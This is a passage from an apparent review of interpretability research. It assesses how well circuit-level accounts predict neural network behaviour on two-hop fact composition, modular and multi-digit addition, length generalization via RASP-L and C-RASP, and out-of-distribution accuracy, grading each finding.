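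*Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) instead reports that networks failed on facts that training had excluded from either the first or the second hop. This is consistent with the idea that each hop is a separate function containing only the facts that training used in that hop. The two papers used different tasks and networks, and neither explains why their first-hop results disagree.

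Even the location of the fault is uncertain. In an ordinary network, Kohli and colleagues could read the bridge around layer 5 for ordinary facts but only from layer 7 for neglected ones, which leaves too few layers for the second lookup. Wang and colleagues had found the bridge at layer 5 in both cases. Sharing layers would help whether the problem is a late bridge or a missing copy, so its success doesn't show which one is the cause.

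*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) tests the storage explanation more directly by training a language model on the first facts while updating only the lower half of its layers, and on the second facts while updating only the upper half. This put every fact where the circuit needs it, but the model still could not combine the invented facts, which counts against storage as a complete explanation. If wrong placement were the only problem, about half of all pairs should have worked even before this change, because half would have been in the right order by luck.

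*DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo et al., 2026) found another obstacle to combining facts in looped networks. The experiment used two non-overlapping sets of 500 entities. During training, the network saw combinations of facts about the first set but only single facts about the second. It then scored 71.1% on new combinations from the first set and 8.3% on combinations from the second, although both passes used the same stored facts.

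The logit lens gave the correct bridge a probability of essentially 100% after the first pass, but the activation there had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to the bridge's *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the word in the input. An activation can be closer to "Michelle" than to any other name, which is enough for the logit lens to identify her, and still be unlike the "Michelle" embedding from which the network learned her birth year.

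To test this, Fu and colleagues changed the activation between the two passes without any further training:

new activation = (1 − α) × old activation + α × embedding of the most likely bridge

Accuracy on the second set rose from 8.3% to 25.9% with α = 0.1 and approached 100% with α around 0.5. The change affects one position at one moment and needs no information about the right answer, so it comes close to Woodward's ideal.

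DiscoLoop is a network with this correction built in. After the first pass, it adds an average of word embeddings, weighted by the probability that the network gives to each word. In the symbolic version of the task, DiscoLoop reached near-perfect accuracy on both sets, while a plain looped network with the same settings stayed below 10% on the second set. When the facts were English sentences, DiscoLoop reached about 95% on the second set. The gain in ordinary language modeling was small. A DiscoLoop model with 440 million weights averaged 50.5 on seven standard tests, compared with 49.3 for the plain loop, with one training run each.

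The plain loop did much better for Kohli and colleagues than for Fu and colleagues, probably in part because of the data. Kohli and colleagues provided 7.2 combinations per combinable fact and left out 5% of the facts, while Fu and colleagues provided two per fact and left out half. DiscoLoop gets a B because it follows from a measured fault and clearly beats the plain loop, but it too lacks a comparison with adding combinations to the training data.

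Representation also seems to matter in pretrained language models. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) describes a way to train facts into a model so that the bridge takes the form that the second hop reads. On Qwen2.5, matching the form at the layer where reading ends gave 62 to 71% accuracy, compared with 57 to 59% at the layer where reading begins.

### Identity bridges

A simpler remedy for the mismatch changes only the training data. In *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, Lin, Chen and Xu (2025) replaced "Michelle" in "Michelle was born in" with the activation that a network produces for "Barack's wife". The network could not continue with neglected facts, so it treated Michelle differently as an answer and as an input. They then added one training example for each bridge, with "Michelle", for instance, as both the input and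 the correct output. With these *identity bridges*, several kinds of transformer learned to answer two-hop questions almost perfectly without seeing any in training, as long as there was only one first relation.

The remedy also worked in a one-layer model that only adds up a score from each word in the question. Such a model has no second step, so it can't look up Michelle and then her birth year. The invented scores below show how it can still answer correctly.

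| Word in the question | Michelle | Laura | 1964 | 1946 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barack | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| wife | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| born in | 0 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 7 | 6 |

Given "Barack", the model now slightly favors 1964. Lin and colleagues prove that this model develops such preferences when trained with identity bridges but not when trained without them. Roughly, the simplest weights that fit all the examples give Barack and Michelle similar rows, so what the model learns about Michelle also affects its output for Barack.

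This shortcut breaks easily. Without the word "wife", the total still favors 1964, which is not when Barack was born. If the model also has to answer "Barack's mother was born in?", then "Barack" must favor two years, and adding up scores cannot match each year to the right relative. As the number of first relations rose from one to nine, accuracy fell in both the one-layer model and standard GPT-2 networks. Smaller starting weights or stronger weight decay helped the GPT-2 networks and brought their activations for "Barack's wife" closer to those for "Michelle", as real two-step reasoning would require.

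*Feature Resemblance* (Xu, Yan and Zhang, 2026) proves a similar result for another simplified transformer. In its experiments, GPT-2 scored 99.7% with identity bridges and 0% without them. But the test questions leave out the first relation. In effect, the network is given "Barack, born in" and is marked correct for answering 1964, his wife's birth year, so the score measures the shortcut rather than two-step reasoning.

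The theory also predicts that a new property of one thing will carry over to a similar thing only if the network learns that the two are alike before it learns the property. This prediction, graded B, held in GPT-2, where the success rate was 100% with training in that order and 0.7% in the reverse order. In Qwen-3-8B, the rates were 75% and 34%.

Identity bridges also get a B. They follow from a diagnosis of the network's internals and work on simple data, but they don't generally repair the two-step circuit that motivated them.

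### Real facts

In *Grokking in the Wild*, Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025) applied the finding about the data mix to facts from Wikipedia. Their source had only about one combination for every two single facts. They used a language model to generate more of both, which raised the number of combinations per single fact to 8 for comparisons and 6.25 for two-hop questions. Some of the generated facts were false but seemed to help anyway. The table shows the best of three runs.

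| Question type | Ordinary data, out-of-distribution | Added data, in-distribution | Added data, out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 59% | 100% | 96% |
| Two-hop | 3% | 93% | 7% |

The paper emphasizes accuracies of 95 to 100%, but for facts outside the training combinations, these apply only to comparisons. Comparisons are also yes-or-no questions, so guessing would get about half of them right. The circuits Wang and colleagues describe imply this difference between the two tasks. However, anyone who had seen only their accuracy curves would have made the same prediction, so it doesn't show that the circuits add predictive value.

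### High accuracy without the circuit

In *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network that has grokked two-hop questions can use facts it learns later. They used shared-layer networks and the same kind of artificial world. After training, they taught each network 2,000 new single facts, along with some old facts and combinations.

The network could immediately use a new fact as the first hop but not as the second, even though it had found the right bridge. This counts against the storage explanation, which predicts success because shared layers should make every stored fact available on both passes. A mismatch between the bridge and its embedding could explain the failure, but He and colleagues did not try the correction that worked for Fu and colleagues.

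They also produced networks whose accuracy rose late, as in grokking, but whose middle layers never showed the bridge. These networks did well on the original test, but when trained on new facts, they memorized the facts and could not combine them with old ones. The logit lens therefore distinguished two kinds of network that the original test did not. The lens gets a B as a warning sign because He and colleagues compared only a few training setups and set no threshold in advance. A bridge may also be present in a form that the lens can't detect.

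### Adding the missing combinations

An obvious alternative to these fixes is to put the neglected facts into training questions. He and colleagues paired neglected facts with ordinary ones, using the neglected facts in both the first and second positions, and tested the network on questions that combined two neglected facts. It learned these within 300,000 steps, while an otherwise similar network without the extra questions took about a million. Both networks computed the bridge in their middle layers and were equally good at using new facts later. Adding the questions was therefore more than three times as fast as waiting for a shared-layer network to grok, and it required no knowledge of the circuit.

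The storage explanation suggests a method that needs even less training data. If neglected facts already work as first hops, training questions need to use them only as second hops. When He and colleagues tried this, it produced the high accuracy without a visible bridge, but the resulting network adapts poorly.

Adding combinations to the training data doesn't help a model combine other facts. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) tested nine ways of enriching the training data. With one method, a model correctly answered 54% of new two-hop questions about people who had appeared in combinations, but only 1% of questions about people who had not. Accuracy for the second group stayed at chance with all nine methods. A developer would therefore need suitable questions for every fact that might matter, which is feasible for 2,000 invented facts but not for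 everything in a large text collection.

*Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) changed only how a GPT-2-like network saw single facts during training, without adding extra combinations or sharing layers. Showing neglected facts in a form that suited the second hop was not enough. The network succeeded when ordinary and neglected facts also shared a representation at the position where the second hop reads them. An ordinary transformer can therefore combine facts that it has seen only alone, at least in a small artificial world. Wang and colleagues' conclusion that transformers need some way to share memory across layers now looks too strong.

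## Predicting errors in arithmetic, on longer inputs and under distribution shift

Researchers saw networks fail on neglected facts before anyone explained why. A description of a network's algorithm would be more useful if it predicted which inputs the network would get wrong before anyone tested them. Arithmetic is a good place to look for such predictions because its algorithms are simple enough to work through by hand.

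### A weak spot in the pizza algorithm

A pizza network averages the two points on the circle that represent its input numbers. *The Clock and the Pizza* derives a weakness from this step. If each number a is at the point (cos(wa), sin(wa)), the average of the points for a and b is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2))

The part in the large brackets is a point on the circle that depends only on the sum. The factor in front depends only on the difference, and its size is the distance of the average from the center. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their average is the center, and so is the average of 2 and 8. The sums are 8 and 10, but later steps receive the same average for both pairs, so they can't produce different answers.

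The network still has to turn the half angle w(a+b)/2 into the full angle w(a+b). It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t for every t. This step keeps the distance from the center as a factor, so every score is multiplied by |cos(w(a−b)/2)|.

The networks in the paper added modulo 59, and the main circles of one pizza network had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. The table shows the multiplier for two pairs of inputs that each add up to 54.

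| Pair | Difference | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 27 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 40 + 14 | 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

With only the first circle, the network should do poorly on 40 + 14 and on every other sum of two numbers that differ by 26. The other two circles should largely compensate for this.

To test the formula, the researchers removed all but one circle from the pizza network's representation of the numbers. Overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at particular differences between the two inputs, as predicted. When they did the same to a clock network, accuracy did not depend on the difference. The pizza network reached 91.4% with three circles and 100% with six. Some of the extra circles place nearly opposite numbers on a main circle close together, and the main circle alone gives low accuracy for those pairs.

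When the researchers described the algorithm, they had already noticed that the network's scores depended on the difference, so that pattern gets a C. They tested a further consequence, the drop to zero, by intervening, and it gets a B, credited to the full circuit description. However, the intact network answers every question correctly, so the formula predicts errors only in a damaged network. It also applies only to networks that arrange numbers on circles, as about a third of the paper's one-layer transformers did.

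*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes clock and pizza networks as versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. That description may better summarize what the networks have in common, but we can't derive this prediction from it, because the weakness comes from a step in which they differ.

### Long chains of carries

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, studied a network that does make mistakes. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. The network writes its answer from left to right, so it has to settle the leading digits first, although carries start on the right. According to their analysis, it computes each middle digit of the answer from three pieces of information:

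1. the sum of the two digits in that column, ignoring carries
2. whether the next column to the right adds up to ten or more, exactly nine, or less
3. whether the column after that adds up to ten or more

This is enough for 45 + 55 but not for 445 + 555. In the first sum, the tens column adds up to nine and the ones column to ten, so the algorithm carries a 1 into the hundreds column and gets 100. In the second, the algorithm finds the thousands digit from the hundreds and tens columns, which both add up to nine. Neither produces a carry by itself, and the ones column, where the carry starts, is too far away for the algorithm to use. It therefore puts 0 in the thousands column and answers 0 instead of 1,000.

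The order of the paper's sections suggests that Quirke and Barez found the failure before they worked out the network's algorithm. They sorted the training questions by the kind of carry each requires, found high, erratic loss on long chains of carries, and later observed that the algorithm explains this behavior. Their introduction nevertheless says that the failure was "predicted by analysis and proved to exist via experimentation". Their reason for sorting the questions this way came from an analysis of addition in general, not from the network's internals, so the circuit gets a C.

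A second network with a different random seed, optimizer and answer format had the same weakness. This suggests that the algorithm is typical of such small networks, but anyone who knew the first network's mistakes would have expected the same weakness in the second.

The diagnosis also shows that a better adder needs to work out uncertain carries before it starts the answer. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024) describes a later model that does this over several positions. The model sorts columns into those that certainly produce a carry, those that certainly don't, and those that add up to nine, which produce a carry only if they receive one. In 555 + 448 = 1,003, the tens and hundreds columns both add up to nine, so they are uncertain until the model accounts for the carry from the ones column.

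### Addition in language models

Work on language models has found similar parts but made few predictions about errors. Kruthoff (2024), in *Carrying over Algorithm in Transformers*, found that the first layer of a small two-layer network mostly adds the digits in each column, while the second determines which columns need a carried 1 and then adds it. Kruthoff also reports suggestive evidence of the same arrangement in three language models with 7 billion weights each.

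Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, derives an expected failure from circuits. Sun removes one connection in a model at a time and records how much this changes the model's performance on a type of problem. These numbers, one per connection, are the model's "soft circuit" for that type. Two soft circuits are similar if their numbers put the connections in a similar order. *Circuit stability* is the average similarity between the soft circuits for different types of problem within a task.

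Sun applied this to Gemma 2, a small Google model with 2 billion weights and over 79,000 connections. The problems were additions of two numbers with one to eight digits each, which gives 64 types. The model's circuits differed depending on whether the longer number came first or second. This suggested that the model had not fully learned that a + b equals b + a, so Sun expected its accuracy to depend on the order. On 1,000 problems of each type, the model tended to do better with the longer number first, in some cases by more than 20%.

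This prediction gets a B. The circuits gave reason to expect that order would matter, but not which order would be harder. It would also be much easier to find the problem by giving the model the same sums in both orders and comparing its accuracy. The addition experiment covers a single model, so it can't show whether models with more stable circuits generalize better than others.

### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

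*Length generalization* is success on inputs longer than any in the training data. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) proposed a way to predict it from the task alone. They used RASP, a programming language whose basic operations correspond to what a transformer's layers can do, such as applying the same function at every position or gathering information from earlier positions, as attention does. RASP has no loops, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Their restricted version, RASP-L, lets a program compare two positions or move to a neighboring one but forbids other arithmetic on positions, such as finding the middle of the input.

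They conjecture that a transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on short inputs is likely to succeed on longer ones under three conditions:

1. A single transformer could solve the task at every length.
2. A short RASP-L program can express the solution.
3. The training data are varied enough to rule out shorter programs that work only at the training lengths.

They tested the conjecture on seven tasks.

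| Task | Short program? | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Count from one number to another | Yes | Nearly perfect at length 100 after training up to 50 |
| Copy symbols without repeats | Yes | Perfect at length 50 after training up to 40 |
| Sort numbers | Yes | Strong at length 50 after training up to 35 |
| Find the most frequent symbol | Yes | Median accuracy of 50% at length 60 after training only up to 10 |
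| Copy symbols with repeats | None found | Failed |
| Add decimal numbers | None found | No better than chance at five or more symbols past the training lengths |
| Parity (whether the number of 1s is even) | None found | Same as addition |

The two copying tasks make the best comparison because they look almost identical. An induction head is enough to copy a string in which no symbol repeats. But if "b" appears twice, there are two candidates for the symbol that follows it, and the network has to keep track of exact positions.

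Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture "primarily *phenomenological*, as opposed to *mechanistic*". It concerns which algorithms transformers can learn, and they don't claim that a trained network's weights match the program. The conjecture's predictions therefore shouldn't be credited to any of the three levels of mechanistic account.

*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) objects that a short program shows what a transformer can represent, not what it will easily learn. A large network with random starting weights mixes many computations and may never learn the short one. This is a good objection to the conjecture as an explanation, but it matters less if the conjecture is only used to predict results, because those predictions can be checked directly.

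### Changing the format of the data

The conjecture also suggests making a hard task easier by rewriting the examples so that a shorter program can solve them. For addition, Zhou and colleagues put a letter before each digit to mark its place and reversed the answer, so 54 + 37 = 91 becomes a5b4 + a3b7 > b1a9. The letters let the network find matching digits without calculating positions. Reversing the answer lets it work out each carry from the digit it has just written.

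They tested the formats on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chains of carries. With the answer reversed, most networks solved these perfectly once the training sums reached more than 40 digits. No network did so when the format included the letters but kept the usual digit order. Other researchers had already found that reversing the digits helps, so the conjecture explains that benefit after the fact.

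For parity, the network had to write down a running result each time it reached a 1, with "+" for even and "−" for odd. Each step then depends only on the previous symbol and the next 1. Most networks trained on lengths above 35 extended this method to length 50.

For the task of finding the most frequent symbol, Zhou and colleagues also designed intermediate steps that look natural to people but require a longer program than the answer itself. Writing out these steps made the network less accurate, as the conjecture implies. This result tests the conjecture better than the successes do, because most people would expect extra steps to help.

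The third condition, varied data, also led to a successful change. Random sums rarely contain long chains of carries, so Zhou and colleagues selected training sums in which chains of every length appeared equally often. Networks trained on these sums could then add longer numbers, even in the ordinary left-to-right format. These changes get a B, credited to the account of learnable algorithms, because they worked as expected but weren't compared with the best format or data mix that an engineer might find by trial and error.

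*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) changes the network instead of the data. Some tasks have no short RASP-L program but can be solved by repeating one short program as many times as the input requires. The researchers therefore trained a network that applies the same layers repeatedly, like the networks that helped with two-hop questions, and adjusted the number of repetitions to the problem. They report that it generalized to longer inputs better than the baseline methods did on tasks including copying, parity and addition.

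### From a conjecture to a theorem

The original conjecture is hard to test strictly, because failing to find a short RASP-L program doesn't prove that none exists. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (Huang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) replaces RASP-L with C-RASP, a precisely defined language for which one can prove that some programs don't exist.

A C-RASP program counts the earlier positions that meet some condition and compares the counts. For example, to check whether a string contains "ab", a program can mark every b that comes right after an a, count the marks, and accept the string if there is at least one. The version for networks that encode position can also look a fixed distance back and select positions in a repeating pattern, such as every second one.

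Their theorem concerns an idealized form of training. For each length n, this training selects a transformer that is correct on all inputs up to length n/2 and is nearly as simple as possible by a measure based largely on the size of its weights. If a C-RASP program solves the task, then from some n onward the selected transformer is also correct on all inputs up to length n. The theorem doesn't give that n, and ordinary training doesn't explicitly search for the simplest transformer.

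Huang and colleagues trained transformers on inputs of length up to 50 and tested them on lengths 101 to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 *regular languages*, which are sets of strings that a simple machine with fixed memory can recognize. They found programs for 13 of the languages and proved that none exists for the other four. Of the 17 languages, the transformers generalized to longer inputs only on the 13 with programs.

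Some of the tasks the transformers failed are easy for people. For example, one language contains the strings of a, b and e whose last letter other than e is b. A person only has to remember one letter to recognize these strings, but no C-RASP program can recognize them, and the transformers failed on longer strings.

These predictions get an A because they follow from the definition of the task, before any training, and did much better than standard measures of task complexity, which use the same information. One such measure puts all the tasks in a single class, so it cannot separate the successes from the failures. Some of the outcomes were already known, because earlier researchers had tested transformers on these languages. But the programs and proofs are either correct or not, which leaves little room to adjust the theory to known results. The credit again goes to an account of learnable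 algorithms, and making the predictions did not require looking inside a trained network.

Later work largely agrees. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) calls C-RASP "highly predictive" of which tasks extend to longer inputs. *Born a Transformer -- Always a Transformer?* (2025) says C-RASP also explains why transformers keep making occasional errors on a task that requires remembering the latest stored value.

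### An apparent counterexample

*Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case in which the prediction seems to fail. Parity has no C-RASP program, but a limited version does. If strings contain at most k copies of the letter a, a program can check whether the number of copies is even by testing whether it is 0, 2, 4 and so on up to k. The theory therefore predicts that transformers will generalize for every k, but they fail to even at values such as k = 50.

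Zetzsche and colleagues reply that the theory guarantees success only with enough training data. For two restricted versions of C-RASP, they prove that the number of examples needed is at most exponential in the size of the shortest program. The earlier bound was doubly exponential. The bound improves because if two programs of limited size ever give different outputs, they do so on some string with a short description, such as "a thousand a's, then a b". Training therefore has to include only strings with short descriptions, not all strings up to an enormous length.

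The program for limited parity grows with k, so the bound on the number of examples grows exponentially with k. Checking whether a string has more than k a's is much easier, because the program only has to store the number k, which takes six binary digits when k is 50. The bound for this task grows only polynomially with k, and in the experiments models generalized much better on it than on limited parity.

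This explanation gets a C for the failure of limited parity and a B for the contrast with counting. The bound is an upper limit on the number of examples needed, so limited parity may need fewer. The unrestricted theory has a deeper problem, which is that its defenders can blame any failure on training inputs that were too short. They can do this because no general method can compute the required length for every C-RASP task. The restricted versions avoid this by giving a definite limit, although it is often far too large to test.

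### Predicting accuracy without looking inside

It is much harder to define exactly how photographs from two hospitals differ than to define a longer input. For such shifts, the usual approach is statistical. In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller and colleagues found that, on many image datasets, out-of-distribution accuracy rises almost linearly with in-distribution accuracy, so the best model on familiar images is usually also the best on unfamiliar ones. Baek and colleagues reported in 2022 that the rate at which pairs of models agree often follows a similar line. Measuring agreement requires no labels, so engineers can use it to estimate accuracy on new images that nobody has labeled.

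These relationships do not always hold. *Inside-Out* (2026) reports that image classifiers trained on tissue slides from random starting weights averaged 93.4% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals and 68.6% on slides from new ones. Classifiers with one kind of pretraining were slightly less accurate on familiar slides, at 91.2%, but much more accurate on new ones, at 83.6%.

In-distribution accuracy is even less helpful when every model is close to perfect. The COGS test has models translate English sentences into logical formulas. Transformers scored 96 to 99% on familiar kinds of sentence and 16 to 35% on new combinations, as *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) recounts. A measure of the network's internals could be most useful in such cases.

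### Scores computed from circuits

*Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, proposes the *Compositional Modularity Index* for this kind of task. The index measures how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one component of the input changes, such as "jump" becoming "walk". Bukkapatnam and Karuturi estimate it by swapping activations between inputs, and they prove that a higher index on the training data gives a tighter upper bound on the extra error from new combinations.

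Across four transformer designs on COGS and on SCAN, the command-translation task, the index had a correlation of 0.94 with out-of-distribution accuracy. Four designs on two tasks make only eight combinations. The reported significance level, below one in a million, requires about 14 or more data points at this correlation, so some points presumably come from the same design on the same task. The designs also differ by construction in how modular they are, so the index may partly identify the design, which an engineer already knows. The index gets a B at most, because a high correlation across four designs doesn't show that it would rank a fifth correctly or do better than a simpler predictor.

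*Inside-Out* directly compares in-distribution accuracy with three related scores, all called DDB and computed from a model's circuits, as predictors of out-of-distribution accuracy. The researchers trained many vision transformers, using six kinds of starting weights and up to 24 training configurations for each. PACS, one of their datasets, contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven kinds of object. Training on one style and testing on another gives 12 shifts. The table averages the results over these shifts, and its last column shows how much of the variation in out-of-distribution accuracy a straight-line fit explains.

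| Predictor | Rank correlation | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 0.88 | 77% |
| DDB, "global" version | 0.88 | 68% |
| DDB, "deep" version | 0.88 | 87% |
| DDB, "out" version | 0.90 | 86% |
| Sharpness | 0.07 | 5% |

The "out" version ranked the models better than in-distribution accuracy did on 10 of the 12 shifts, but mostly by small margins. The other two versions did no better on average. Two of the versions fit a straight line more closely, which helps estimate a model's actual accuracy but not choose the best model. The scores get a B because they rank models better only when the right version is used.

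A second score from the same work, the *Circuit Shift Score*, is for monitoring a single model after deployment. It measures how much the model's circuit on new images differs from its circuit on familiar ones. One version keeps only the strongest connections in each circuit. If both circuits keep 100 connections and share 60, there are 140 distinct connections, and the distance is 1 − 60/140, or 0.57. The researchers set the alarm threshold using images altered artificially, for example by adding fog or blur. On three of the four datasets, they tested the score on images from new hospitals, regions or artistic styles, which is a better test than reusing the same alterations. But on ImageNet, most of the test shifts were also artificial, and some, such as snow and frost, had been used to set the threshold.

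### A clearer win over in-distribution accuracy

Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2026), in *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?*, tested a score that requires no images from the new domain. They extract a separate circuit for each class in each training domain, such as one for dogs in photographs and another for dogs in paintings. A robust model should use similar circuits for dogs in both styles and different circuits for dogs and horses. The *Circuit Alignment Score* is

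average similarity within a class − average similarity between classes

For example, suppose the photograph and painting circuits have a similarity of 0.8 for dogs and 0.7 for horses, while the two dog–horse comparisons give 0.3 and 0.2. The score is the difference between the two averages, 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and we can calculate it without knowing what the circuits compute.

They compared 48 models, covering four network designs, four training methods and three forms of regularization. For each test, they left one domain out of training and used the score to predict how the models would rank on it. Office-Home and DomainNet are larger image collections with 65 and 345 classes. The table gives rank correlations with accuracy on the domain left out. The first two rows use different measures of similarity between two circuits.

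| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit alignment, best similarity measure | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Circuit alignment, weakest similarity measure | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Accuracy on held-out images from the training domains | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| Agreement between models | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Path norm | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

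The score gets an A because it beat in-distribution accuracy on all three collections with every similarity measure that Banerjee and colleagues tried. It also beat agreement between models, which uses unlabeled images from the new domain. This result is evidence for the general idea that robust models reuse their circuits, since the method doesn't describe an algorithm. The size of the advantage is less certain. It almost disappears with the weakest similarity measure, and Banerjee and colleagues both developed the score and ran the comparison. In-distribution accuracy also did much better on PACS in *Inside-Out*, where the models varied more widely in quality, so the strength of this baseline depends on which models are compared.

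The method also needs several training domains. With only one, there is nothing to compare across domains, and the correlations fall to between about 0.39 and 0.52. Extracting the circuits requires some additional training. When Banerjee and colleagues used the score to choose models for the cartoon domain of PACS, the best model was among the top five. Ranking the models by ordinary validation accuracy would have required testing seven to find it.
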